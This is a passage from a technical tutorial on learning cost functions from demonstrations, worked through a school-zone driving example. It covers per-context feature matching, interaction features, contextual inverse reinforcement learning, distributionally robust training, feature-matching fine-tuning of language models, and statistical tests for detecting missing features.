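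Retraining on the new mix restores the match on average but makes the model worse near schools. The weight becomes −1.05, and the model goes fast on 74% of trips both near schools and on open roads. Its residuals are +0.64 near schools and −0.16 on open roads, which cancel on average because only a fifth of the trips are near schools. A planner that minimised this cost would always go fast, even near schools.

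Adding a feature, "speed near a school", solves the problem. It is 1 when the car goes fast near a school and 0 otherwise. If the weights start at zero and the contexts are equally common, the residual on speed is 0 but the residual on the new feature is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the first step raises the cost of speed near schools. The model then slows down there, which makes its overall average speed too low, so the next step lowers the cost of speed in general. The weights settle at −2.197 on speed and +4.394 on speed near a school.

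On open roads the cost of going fast is then −2.197, which gives a probability of 90%. Near schools it is −2.197 + 4.394 = 2.197, which gives 10%. Because the model matches the demonstrated behaviour in both contexts, the averages match for any mix of trips, and the weights are the same whether 50% or 20% of trips are near schools.

If these weights are the driver's true ones, the speed-only model's cost under the equal mix was 0.88 per trip higher than the driver's, despite its exact match. The equal-cost guarantee did not apply because the true cost was not a weighted sum of the features the model had matched.

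### Multiplying features by functions of the context

"Speed near a school" is the product of a feature (speed) and a function of the context (1 near a school, 0 elsewhere). In general, matching in every context is the same as matching every such product:

r(z) = 0 in every context ⇔ ∑ P(z) h(z) r(z) = 0 for every bounded function h

If the residual is zero in every context, every term of the sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every h, it is zero for an h that is 1 in one context and 0 in all the others. The sum then reduces to that context's residual, so that residual is zero. If the context varies continuously, as traffic density does, h can be set equal to the residual itself. The sum is then the average squared residual, which is zero only if the residual is zero in almost every context.

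Statisticians call the left side a conditional moment restriction. *Efficiency of Z-estimators indexed by the objective functions* (2015) notes that it implies infinitely many ordinary equations, one for each bounded function of the context. *Functional Generalized Empirical Likelihood Estimation for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2022) replaces the conditional restriction with such equations over a sufficiently rich class of functions. Under the paper's conditions on that class, the error in the estimated parameters still shrinks as 1/√n with n observations.

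Two functions, a constant and the school indicator, are enough to ensure a match in each of two contexts, but no short list is enough when the context is continuous. Suppose traffic density z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a learner matches the averages of both speed and speed × z. Its speed could still have a residual of 0.1 × (6z² − 6z + 1), which is +0.1 on empty and jammed roads and −0.05 at z = 0.5. Both this residual and its product with z average to zero.

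### What interaction features cost in data

Statisticians call products like "speed near a school" **interaction features**. They keep the cost linear in the weights and the learning problem convex, so the maximum-entropy fit works as before. But they add weights, which leaves less data to estimate each one.

With 100 trips split equally between the two contexts, the standard error of the single speed weight is 0.2. If each context has its own speed weight, the standard error of each rises to 0.47, because each is estimated from only 50 trips and the driver's behaviour varies less within a context. If only 20 of the 100 trips pass schools, the standard error of the school weight is 0.75. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 280 school trips, or 1,400 trips in all.

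The number of products can also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no properties of the context (school nearby, rain, darkness and so on) define 1,024 combinations. Giving each of 15 features a separate weight in each combination requires 15,360 weights, most of them with little or no data. Multiplying each feature by one property at a time requires only 165 weights, including the original 15, but cannot express a preference that applies only near schools in the dark.

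### Weights that depend on the context

Instead of adding features, a learner can let the weights vary. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, describe a context by d non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Each number has its own list of k feature weights, wᵢ, and the weights in a context are a blend of these lists:

λ(z) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_d w_d

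In the example, z is (1, 0) near a school and (0, 1) on an open road, with speed weights of 2.197 and −2.197. A road at the edge of a school zone might have a z of (0.5, 0.5), and the model would give it a speed weight of zero without any recordings from such roads. That prediction may be wrong, but a table with a separate weight for each recorded context would have no weight for such a road at all.

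After each demonstration, the learner plans for the same context and changes each wᵢ by zᵢ times the residual. The gradient is therefore an average of products of context and features, so this form of **contextual inverse reinforcement learning** is equivalent to using interaction features. But the planner returns a single optimal policy, so the method has the same trouble with ties and inconsistent demonstrators as maximum margin planning. Belogolovsky and colleagues assume an optimal demonstrator, and their loss is zero when the demonstrator's policy is optimal in every context.

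One demonstration per context is enough, because the noise in single trips averages out over many contexts. After T contexts, the excess loss is at most of order:

√(dk) / ((1 − γ)√T)

The number of contexts needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to dk. Going from 15 shared weights to 150 (d = 10 context numbers by k = 15 features) multiplies it by ten. A second version of the method replaces dk with log(dk), so the same change would less than double the number of contexts, but the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Belogolovsky and colleagues also extend the ellipsoid method for learning from surprises, and their bound on the number of mistakes grows roughly with (dk)².

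They compared these methods in a highway simulator in which the context set the priorities. An ambulance may leave the road to save time, while a bus should avoid both collisions and the verge. The methods that follow the gradient did well in contexts they had not seen, and needed fewer demonstrations than the ellipsoid method, despite its better theoretical rate in the tested setting. (They could reuse old demonstrations, which the theory doesn't allow for.)

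Belogolovsky and colleagues also tested the contextual method on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They built a simulator from hospital records in which the context was a patient's fixed characteristics, such as age, and the actions were doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The contextual method came close to the demonstrator's total reward even though it often chose different actions. Learning from single truncated trajectories instead of exact feature expectations reduced the relative reward by less than 0.5%. Behavioural cloning almost always chose the right action for patients in the training data, but did poorly on new patients until it had far more data.

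The simulation gave the contextual method an advantage, because the method was given the dynamics and, in the main experiment, the correct form of reward. For records of real clinicians, the true reward is unknown, so the researchers could measure only how often the learned policy chose the clinician's action. They report high agreement for patients outside the training data.

### Predicting the weights while driving

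Real driving has the same problem as the school example. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, found that one set of weights did not work across situations. For example, keeping to the centre of the lane matters on a straight road, but drivers deviate from it in curves. In an earlier paper, *Driving with Style* (2019), the same group had learned separate weights for different driving environments. That works only if someone has listed the environments beforehand and the car can detect which one it is in.

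*Driving Style Encoder* trains a neural network to predict the weights instead. In each planning cycle, the planner generates a large set of possible manoeuvres. The network reads their features and actions, and outputs 15 weights for the next cycle. If λ(z) = g(z, Θ), where Θ stands for the network's parameters, the gradient is:

∑ P(z) r(z) · ∂g(z, Θ)/∂Θ

This is again a sum of residuals multiplied by functions of the context, but here training also changes those functions. If the network cannot distinguish two situations, training can therefore stop when their residuals cancel, even if neither residual is zero.

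Rosbach and colleagues drove a prototype car three times around a course in Hamburg. They compared the network with a single set of weights and with a method that sorted the demonstrations into clusters, each with its own weights. During training, the expected distance between the model's plans and the human's driving fell by 78% for the network, 74% for the clusters and 60% for the single set. These percentages are hard to compare, and may exaggerate the network's advantage, because the methods started from different distances and the network's was high.

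On separate test stretches, the network's plans were 21% closer to the human's than the clusters' were in sharp curves and when turning at traffic lights. The network did about as well as weights learned for each situation, and 13% better when stopping and starting at lights. But in plain lane following it did worse than both. The researchers suggest that its weights varied more than such a simple situation required.

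Another approach keeps the weights fixed and changes the features. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) learns a function for each feature that adjusts the feature's value to the situation. How a robot handles a cup, for example, may matter more near electronics. In the school example, an adjusted feature could be 1 for fast driving near schools and for slow driving on open roads, and a single weight of 2.197 would match both contexts. The data still have to determine the effect of context, but on the features instead of the weights.

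### Preparing for the worst context

None of these remedies helps if the features needed are unavailable. A learner could then at least avoid doing very badly in any one context. Research on prediction has developed this idea under the name **group distributionally robust optimization**. Let L(z) be the average loss in context z, such as −log of the probability the model gave to the driver's choice. The learner solves:

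min over λ of max over mixes q of ∑ q(z) L(z)

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses this for medical data in which each group of patients has had different tests. The mix of groups in the training data depends on which tests doctors ordered, and it may change, as the share of school trips did. The worst mix puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the highest group loss.

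The table applies it to the driver for whom 20% of trips pass schools.

| Model | Fast near schools | Fast on open roads | Loss near schools | Loss on open roads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only, best average | 74% | 74% | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Speed only, best worst case | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| With speed near a school | 10% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Worst-case training nearly halves the loss near schools but raises the average loss. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) found the same trade-off in simulations, where ordinary training had the lowest average loss and the highest loss for the minority group. Some intermediate settings lowered the minority group's loss while raising the average only slightly.

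The residuals still cancel under worst-case training, and only the new feature removes them. The worst-case solution is also the best fit for some mix of contexts, here an equal one, so the residuals of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel under that mix instead of the real one.

The method also needs group labels. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) assumes that every training example has one, and warns that a low loss for the worst group in training may not carry over to new data. If every trip is its own context, the worst context may just be the most unusual trip. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid both the need for labels and the focus on single trips by protecting every subpopulation above a chosen size, without having to know in advance which ones matter. Their tests involved wine quality, word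 similarity and predicting reoffending, so how well this would work for learned costs is an open question.

### Matching features for each prompt

Jelassi and colleagues, whose language models learned to match the internal activations produced by reference text, built the match in each context directly into the loss. The context c is a prompt, y is the reference completion, and ŷ is a completion from the model. The loss squares the residual within each context before averaging:

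L_FM = E_c ‖ E[φ(ŷ) | c] − E[φ(y) | c] ‖²

Squaring each context's residual before averaging keeps residuals of opposite sign from cancelling. For the speed-only model with two equally common contexts, the residuals are 0.4 and −0.4, so the pooled residual is 0, but the loss is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.16. If the features are rich enough to tell any two distributions apart, the loss is zero only when the model's completions have the same distribution as the reference text for every prompt.

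The difficulty is that each prompt in the data has only one reference completion, so its average E[φ(y) | c] is unknown. Jelassi and colleagues replace the average with the single completion, and call the result the conditional feature-matching loss, L_CFM. The two losses differ only by the variance of the reference features within each context:

L_FM = L_CFM − E_c[ Var(φ(y) | c) ]

In the driving example, a single recorded trip has a speed of 0 or 1, and the model's average is 0.5. The squared difference is always 0.25, so L_CFM = 0.25. The variance within each context is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so L_FM = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, as before. The variance does not depend on the model, so both losses have the same gradient, and a learner can minimise L_FM without computing it. The identity removes the bias from using one completion, but the noise remains and has to average out over similar prompts, through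 the parameters they share.

To follow the gradient, the model writes four completions for each prompt and learns by trial, with this reward for completion j:

reward = 2φ(ŷⱼ) · φ(y) − 2φ(ŷⱼ) · (average of φ over the other three completions)

The first term rewards completions that resemble the reference, and the second penalises those that resemble the model's other attempts. For the driver near schools, going fast has an expected reward of 2 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.8, or −2 times the residual there. On open roads it is +0.8. In the experiments, the researchers also rescaled the features to keep a few strongly correlated ones from dominating, so training only approximately minimised the loss above.

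There is a cost function implicit in this procedure. Suppose the learner also pays a penalty of 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model q. The best distribution for each prompt is then:

p(y | c) ∝ q(y | c) · exp(−χ_c · φ(y))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with the original model as its starting point and the vector χ_c in place of λ. The vector differs from prompt to prompt and equals 2β times that prompt's remaining residual. If q goes fast half the time and β = 10, χ_c is about 1.54 near schools, where the learner goes fast on 18% of trips, and −1.54 on open roads, where it goes fast on 82%. A larger β brings these figures closer to 10% and 90%.

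Jelassi and colleagues call the method **energy-based fine-tuning** because physicists call the cost in such a formula an energy. However, they did not use the penalty in their experiments, and the method never calculates χ_c. It produces a policy, so a planner has no cost function to use on a new problem.

### Comparison with other fine-tuning

The two alternatives in their experiments were supervised fine-tuning, which is the usual next-token training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model gets a reward only if its program passes all the tests. The table gives each method's best results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on programming questions.

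| Method | Solved with most likely tokens | Solved in at least one of 16 tries | Next-token loss | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Verifiable rewards | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Feature matching solved slightly more problems than reinforcement learning on test results, without using any tests. Reinforcement learning made the model much worse at predicting the reference answers and left its features further from those of the reference answers than before training. The feature losses are values of L_CFM, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. On a single randomly sampled answer, however, reinforcement learning that started from a model with some supervised training did best, at 52.9% against 51.0% for feature matching.

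All the programs used for training were in Python. On problems in eight other programming languages, supervised training lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%, while feature matching raised it to 52.4% and training with verifiable rewards raised it to 53.1%. In translation, feature matching scored 0.725 on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, compared with 0.717 for supervised training and 0.697 for reinforcement learning, which here used a different automatic score as its reward.

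It is less clear that the match in each context explains these gains. On raw code without questions, feature matching and supervised training ended with almost the same feature loss (0.320 and 0.321), yet feature matching solved 54.8% of the problems and supervised training 50.4%. The researchers varied the features, the model size and the mixture with next-token training. They did not compare their method with one that matched only the averages over all prompts, which would show how much the match within each prompt contributes.

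The method is also slow. One pass through the programming questions took half an hour on one processor with supervised training, 28 hours on two with verifiable rewards, and about 36 hours with feature matching, in a version the researchers describe as under-optimised. The improvement held for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the largest they tried. The better match also held in completions longer than those used in training.

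## What does a mismatch in some contexts reveal about missing features?

Differences between modelled and demonstrated behaviour within each context can show which features a learned cost lacks. Suppose a model drives too fast in some places and too slowly in others. If all the places where it drives too fast are near schools, the cost probably needs a feature that involves schools.

### From residuals to a suspect

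The diagnosis has five steps:

1. Fit the cost until the overall residual is close to zero.
2. Sort the recordings by context and compute the residual for each feature within each group.
3. Divide each residual by its standard error, to see whether chance could explain it.
4. Look for a property that the groups with positive residuals share and the groups with negative residuals lack.
5. Turn that property into a candidate feature and test it.

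The driver goes fast on 10% of trips near schools and 90% of trips on open roads, but the model's only feature is speed. Suppose the recordings cover 100 trips and also note whether it was raining. The driver went fast on 50 of the trips, so the fitted model goes fast half the time everywhere.

| Context | Trips | Driver went fast | Residual | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, dry | 30 | 2 | +0.43 | 4.7 |
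| School, rain | 20 | 3 | +0.35 | 3.1 |
| Open road, dry | 30 | 26 | −0.37 | −4.0 |
| Open road, rain | 20 | 19 | −0.45 | −4.0 |

The model fits all four groups badly, and both positive residuals are for trips near schools. Rain does not separate the groups in the same way. The driver went fast on 22 of the 40 wet trips, which gives a residual of −0.05, well within chance.

With many groups and features, some residuals will look large by chance. Even if the cost function were missing no features, about five out of 100 residuals would be more than two standard errors from zero. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors reduces the chance of any false alarm among the 100 to about 5%.

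The proof behind Abbeel and Ng's sample-size result gives a more cautious threshold that doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. If k averages of features between 0 and 1 are each taken over m independent recordings, the probability that any average differs from its expected value by more than τ is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m). With two contexts and 50 trips in each, τ is 0.21 at 95% confidence. A residual of 0.4 is well above that, provided the model was not fitted to the trips used for the check.

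The observations must also be independent. Abbeel and Ng's two-minute drives each contain 1,200 samples, but a car in the right lane is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Counting those samples as 1,200 separate observations would make the standard errors far too small, so it is safer to count each drive as one observation.

### Testing a feature before adding it

Let ψ be the candidate feature, w its weight and ψ̂ its average in the recordings. Adding it to the cost changes the log-likelihood to:

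ℓ(λ, w) = −λ · μ̂ − wψ̂ − log Z(λ, w)

The derivative with respect to w has the same form as for any other weight:

∂ℓ/∂w = E_p[ψ] − ψ̂

At w = 0 the candidate has no effect on the cost, so p is the model already fitted. The gradient is therefore the candidate's residual under that model, and computing it requires no refitting.

If this residual is zero, the gradient is zero for every weight, old and new. Because the negative log-likelihood is convex, the current weights with w = 0 are then the best fit. If the residual is not zero, a small weight with the same sign as the residual improves the fit. So testing for a missing feature is the same as testing whether its residual is zero.

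Half the trips pass a school. The model goes fast on half of those and the driver on a tenth, so "speed near a school" averages 0.25 for the model and 0.05 for the driver. The residual is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. With 100 trips the standard error is 0.025, so the residual is eight standard errors from zero. (This standard error is corrected for the speed weight having been estimated from the same trips. Without the correction it would be 0.035.) "Speed in rain" has a residual of −0.02, which is less than one standard error from zero.

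Weaker preferences take more data to detect. If the driver went fast on 45% of trips near schools and 55% on open roads, the same test would need about 400 trips to reach two standard errors.

Statisticians call this the score test, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1948. Economists call it the Lagrange multiplier test and apply it to choice models with the same exponential form as the maximum-entropy model. *Convenient Specification Tests for Logit and Probit Models* shows how to test for omitted variables with an ordinary linear regression. *Regression-based specification tests for the multinomial logit model* (1987) covers choices among several options. It also tests the assumption that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. This assumption causes the maximum-entropy model to give too much probability to a route that the map splits into ten near-copies.

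A large residual shows that the cost lacks something, but it does not show that the candidate feature is the right addition. If most schools have speed bumps outside, "speed near a speed bump" would also have a large residual. Telling the two candidates apart requires trips that pass a school or a speed bump but not both.

### Gradient plots and outlier scores

*Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* recommends plotting the individual elements of the gradient. For each demonstration, the learner samples a trajectory from the model in the same context and takes the difference between their features. If the model fits well, these differences average zero. But fitting forces the overall average to zero for any feature already in the cost, so the plot is most useful with the points sorted by context or time. In the school example, the differences in speed average zero overall but +0.4 near schools.

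The same chapter gives a score for finding individual trips that the model explains poorly:

log p(τ) = −cost(τ) − log Z

A highly negative score marks the trip as an outlier. When Z is too hard to compute, the chapter replaces −log Z with the cost of the best trajectory:

log p(τ) ≈ min cost − cost(τ)

The approximate score needs only a planner. On the earlier routes to the hospital, with a weight of 0.834 per unguarded turn, the exact scores for 0, 1 and 2 turns are −0.48, −1.32 and −2.15, and the approximate scores are 0, −0.83 and −1.67. Within one context, the two scores rank trips identically because they differ only by a constant, but that constant changes between contexts. If a journey has 1,000 routes with the same learned cost, each has an exact score of −6.9, although none of them is unusual. The approximate score is 0 for all of them, so it is less likely to raise a false alarm.

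The score identifies unusual trips but can miss a systematic error completely. In the school example, the speed-only model gives both choices a probability of one half, so every trip scores −0.69 and none stands out. The score works better when only 20% of trips pass schools. The fitted model then gives driving fast a probability of 74%, so slow trips score lower, and 69% of them pass a school.

For continuous controls such as steering and braking, the chapter approximates the model with a normal distribution around the best plan. The gap between each recorded control and the expected one can then be measured in standard deviations, so an analyst can search for braking that is three standard deviations harder than predicted. Even if the model is correct, braking that hard would occur about once in 740 decisions, or every 74 seconds at ten independent decisions a second. One such event therefore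 means little, but a cluster at the same junction is worth investigating.

### Other causes of a mismatch

A missing feature is only one possible cause of a mismatch. The planner may have failed, the dynamics model may be wrong, the recordings may mix several demonstrators, or the demonstrator may have known something that isn't in the data. In these cases, adding features to the cost function could hide the real problem.

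Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* shows how to distinguish a bad cost function from an inaccurate simulator or a failure to minimise the cost. Suppose engineers train a helicopter controller in a simulator to minimise the squared distance from a desired position, and it flies much worse than a human pilot. If it flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, the simulator is wrong. If it also flies badly in the simulator, the engineers should compare the controller's cost with the pilot's. If the pilot's cost is lower, the learning algorithm has failed to minimise the cost. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, the cost function is at fault, because the pilot flies better.

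The cost comparison also works for learned costs. In the drive across town, when a crossing turn counts as 3.5 minutes, High Street costs 19 and River Road 17.5. If the planner returns High Street on a day when the driver took River Road, it has missed an available lower-cost route. A faulty planner can still pass this test if its route costs less than the driver's. With a maximum-entropy model, a second check is to simulate many trips with the learned policy and compare their feature averages with those the learning algorithm computed.

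The engineer can check the dynamics without a cost function by predicting the next state from each recorded state and action, then comparing the prediction with the recording. If roadworks push half the cars that choose the left lane back into the right one, a model without the roadworks will make wrong predictions there, whatever the driver prefers. This check cannot detect a driver's mistaken beliefs, such as that High Street is closed, and the easiest way to find those is to ask the driver.

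It is harder to detect that the demonstrations come from several people. Suppose one driver goes fast 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, regardless of the road, and each makes half the trips in every context. A model that goes fast half the time has zero residual in every context, but its residual is −0.4 for the first driver and +0.4 for the second. If the recordings identify the driver, sorting the trips by driver reveals the difference.

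If they do not, repeated choices within a trip can still show that something varies. With two choices per trip, one driver who goes fast half the time would go fast both times on 25% of trips, but the mixture does so on 41%. The variance of the number of fast choices per trip is 0.82 for the mixture, while the model predicts 0.5. Fiorentini, Sentana and Amengual (2024), in *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, analyse a general test of this kind, which compares the spread of the residuals with the spread that the model predicts. Their analysis supports reading a difference as a sign of unobserved variation between the people choosing. With only one choice per trip, the test cannot detect the mixture, because a mixture of drivers and a single inconsistent driver both go fast half the time.

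A single driver can also produce extra spread. One who is sometimes late would produce the same pattern as several different drivers if the data do not record lateness. If one driver's choices are more alike within a trip than across trips, the driver is probably responding to something unrecorded. If the choices vary without any pattern, the driver may be responding to unrecorded information that changes from moment to moment, or may simply be inconsistent, and the data are not enough to tell which.

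### When another feature hides the missing one

Residuals cannot reveal a missing feature if the cost includes another feature that equals it in every recording. Suppose the recordings have schools on every narrow road and nowhere else, and the cost includes speed and "speed on a narrow road" but not "speed near a school". The fit puts a weight of −2.197 on speed and +4.394 on speed on a narrow road. Both values are correct, but the second belongs on speed near a school. The model still matches the driver in every recorded context, so "speed near a school" has a residual of exactly zero.

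More recordings of the same roads would not reveal the mistake, which appears only on narrow roads without a school and wide roads with one. On a narrow road without a school, the driver goes fast 90% of the time and the model 10%, so the residual (model minus driver) is −0.8. On a wide road with a school, the residual is +0.8. This error is more dangerous because the model goes fast near a school much more often than the driver does.

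A few exceptions in the training data can be enough to show that one feature is standing in for another. Suppose 5 of 100 trips on narrow roads pass no school. The fitted model then goes fast on 14% of all narrow-road trips. On the 95 trips that pass a school, the residual is only 0.04, about one standard error. But on the other five, the driver will usually go fast at least four times. If the model were right, the probability of that would be about 0.2%. An engineer who suspects this kind of substitution should look for such exceptions, or collect demonstrations in places where the two features don't occur together.

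### How much can a missing feature cost?

When the features can express only part of the true cost, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the loss is proportional to the largest error in any one state. To find the constant, write the cost as:

c(s) = λ · φ(s) + e(s)

Here e(s) is the part that no choice of weights can express.

When the features match, only e can make the learner's cost differ from the demonstrator's, by at most 2 max|e| per step. Adding up the discounted steps gives:

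C(π_learner) − C(π_demonstrator) ≤ 2 max|e| / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss can be 20 times the largest error in a single state, and with 0.99, 200 times. An imperfect feature match adds to the loss.

The bound usually overstates the extra cost, because it assumes that the largest errors always hurt the learner and help the demonstrator. In the school example, each trip has a single choice of speed, and the speed-only cost is wrong by up to 2.197, so the bound is twice that, or 4.39 per trip. The model's actual extra cost is 0.88.

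If the part of the driver's cost that the model cannot express is a single missing feature with weight w, and all the other features match, the extra cost is exactly w times the missing feature's residual, here 4.394 × 0.20 = 0.88. Once the weight is known, the residual from the zero-weight test therefore also gives the extra cost, but only for the contexts in the recordings. For example, the model with the narrow-road feature has no extra cost on the recorded roads, but on a wide road with a school it incurs 1.76 more per trip than the driver.

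### Low confidence in every available cost

All these tests need a candidate feature or a way to group the recordings. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, looked for a warning sign that needs neither. They split the weights of a maximum-entropy model into a direction θ of length 1 and a size β:

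p(τ) ∝ exp(−β θ · φ(τ))

The direction of the cost function's weight vector, θ, describes how the person trades off the features, and its size, β, describes how consistently they follow those trade-offs. One method computes the probability of many combinations of θ and β for each demonstration. If low values of β are the most probable for every θ, no cost function available to the robot explains the demonstration well, and the robot can stop and ask for help.

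They tested this with 12 people, who each guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's cost had three features: smoothness of motion (the sum of squared speeds), distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The results differed between four situations:

- **Avoiding the laptop.** The cost had the right feature, and 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. Two demonstrations that came too close to the laptop lowered the confidence for the whole set.
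- **Avoiding the person's body.** The cost had no such feature. Confidence was low for all weights, and lower still with all 12 demonstrations together.
- **Avoiding the body from another starting position.** Some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. For these, the method wrongly gave high confidence to a cost that cared only about the laptop. Other paths ignored the laptop and produced low confidence.
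- **Staying close to the table.** The cost had the feature, but its best trajectory drops to the table at once and stays there, whereas most people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations looked noisy. All 12 together identified the correct weights with reasonably high confidence.

In the third situation, the laptop served as a proxy for the person's body, just as road width did for schools. The last situation shows the opposite error, in which a complete set of features looks inadequate because people find the ideal behaviour unnatural.

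Confidence is also a single number for the whole model, so it can't show how the fit varies between contexts. In the school example, the speed weight is zero, so confidence is as low as it can be, although the driver is consistent within each context. A driver who chose at random would produce the same result, and only the residuals by context would distinguish the two. When 20% of trips pass schools, the weight's magnitude is 1.05, so confidence is higher even though the model is worse near schools.

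Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. For these, they estimated confidence from how efficient the push was. If the robot's only feature is height above the table, a straight downward push is an efficient way to change it. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the arm a little is inefficient, so the person probably wanted to change something else. In recordings from 12 more people, confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017).

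In a final study, 12 participants corrected a robot that was carrying a cup. One version learned equally from every push, and the other learned less when its confidence was low. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the second version had significantly smaller errors in the features (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second version, but they did not think it understood the task better. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push it cannot explain avoids learning the wrong thing, but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

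### Information missing from the recordings

Sorting by context works only if someone recorded the relevant part of the context. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which doctors always choose treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, a standard method may infer that B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. An equally good explanation is that the doctors chose correctly using information missing from the data.

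Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and estimate how much information must be missing. They first fit one reward to all the recorded trajectories. They then keep that reward fixed and, for each trajectory, look for the smallest adjustment to it that makes the recorded actions look optimal. Each adjustment is a set of smooth bumps at different places in the recorded state space, with a separate height for each action. The average total height of the bumps measures the missing information. A bump counts once per trajectory however many decisions it affects, because one fact about a patient can explain several treatments.

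The tests used simulated navigation tasks with hidden instructions to go left or right, a simulator of cancer treatment, and hospital records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care. Accuracy in the table is the share of recorded actions that the model reproduces. For navigation, it covers only the places where the hidden instruction matters.

| Task | Information available to the learner | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Size of change |
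|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden instruction, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden instruction, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden instructions, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but the least useful feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
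| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The last column is the most informative because the size of the change closely follows the amount of hidden information. Two decisions that depend on the same instruction need about the same change as one decision, while two separate instructions need more than twice as much. In intensive care, adding weak predictors to the time barely reduces the change, while adding all the recorded measurements reduces it by more than half. The higher accuracy is expected, because the method fits each trajectory's change to the same actions it then reproduces, and it has no such change for a new patient.

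The method also shows where information is missing. In the navigation tasks, the changes were concentrated where the paths divided. When the learner on the cancer task was given only the time, the changes were largest near months 3, 9 and 22, where the ordinary model made the most mistakes.

The remaining 5.63 in intensive care is harder to interpret. Clinicians may have seen things at the bedside that nobody recorded, but inconsistent decisions would also require changes to the reward. The method counts both as missing information because it assumes near-optimal decisions. The sizes of these changes also depend on settings such as how strongly the policy favours the best action, so they are comparable within a task but not necessarily between tasks.

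### Features that demonstrators neglect

A cost can contain every relevant feature and still be wrong if people did not demonstrate one of them carefully. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The learned cost gives the laptop little weight, although the person cares about it. Feature matching cannot reveal this error, because the low weight reproduces the careless demonstrations.

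One method looks at how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A feature's value should vary less if the person controls it carefully. Because some features naturally vary more than others, the method simulates demonstrators who attend to each feature and demonstrators who ignore it. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variances. The robot names those features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It needs to ask because the person may not care about those features.

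In simulation, the demonstrator gave 10 initial demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. When one feature was neglected, asking about features with suspicious variance recovered the true reward better than asking about random ones. The advantage was less consistent across pairs of neglected features. When the neglected feature was distance from the table, the learned reward performed well from the start, because attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights.

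Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the neglected feature. Normalised reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its behaviour.

This is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether variance can identify that feature. Much of the gain also came from how the learner used the new demonstrations. When the robot named a feature, the learner treated the new demonstrations as informative mainly about that feature and the original ones as informative about the rest. Without this weighting, naming the feature produced a change of −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions.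 When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were not statistically significant. However, people reported focusing on the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem.

Variance can also mislead when preferences depend on the context. The driver in the school example goes fast on half of all trips, so the variance of this yes-or-no feature is 0.25, the highest possible. A test across all trips might therefore suggest that the driver doesn't care about speed, even though the variance within each context is only 0.09. Variance also can't show whether the demonstrator cared about a feature that the training setting kept constant, since it would be low either way.

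## How are missing features found and added?

The zero-weight test can evaluate a candidate feature, but someone has to think of the candidate first. If the residuals suggest no obvious candidate, a program can search for the feature, or a person can teach it to a robot directly.

### Feature induction

Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, automated the search for maximum-entropy models in general. Their method, **feature induction**, repeats four steps:

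1. Fit the weights of the current features.
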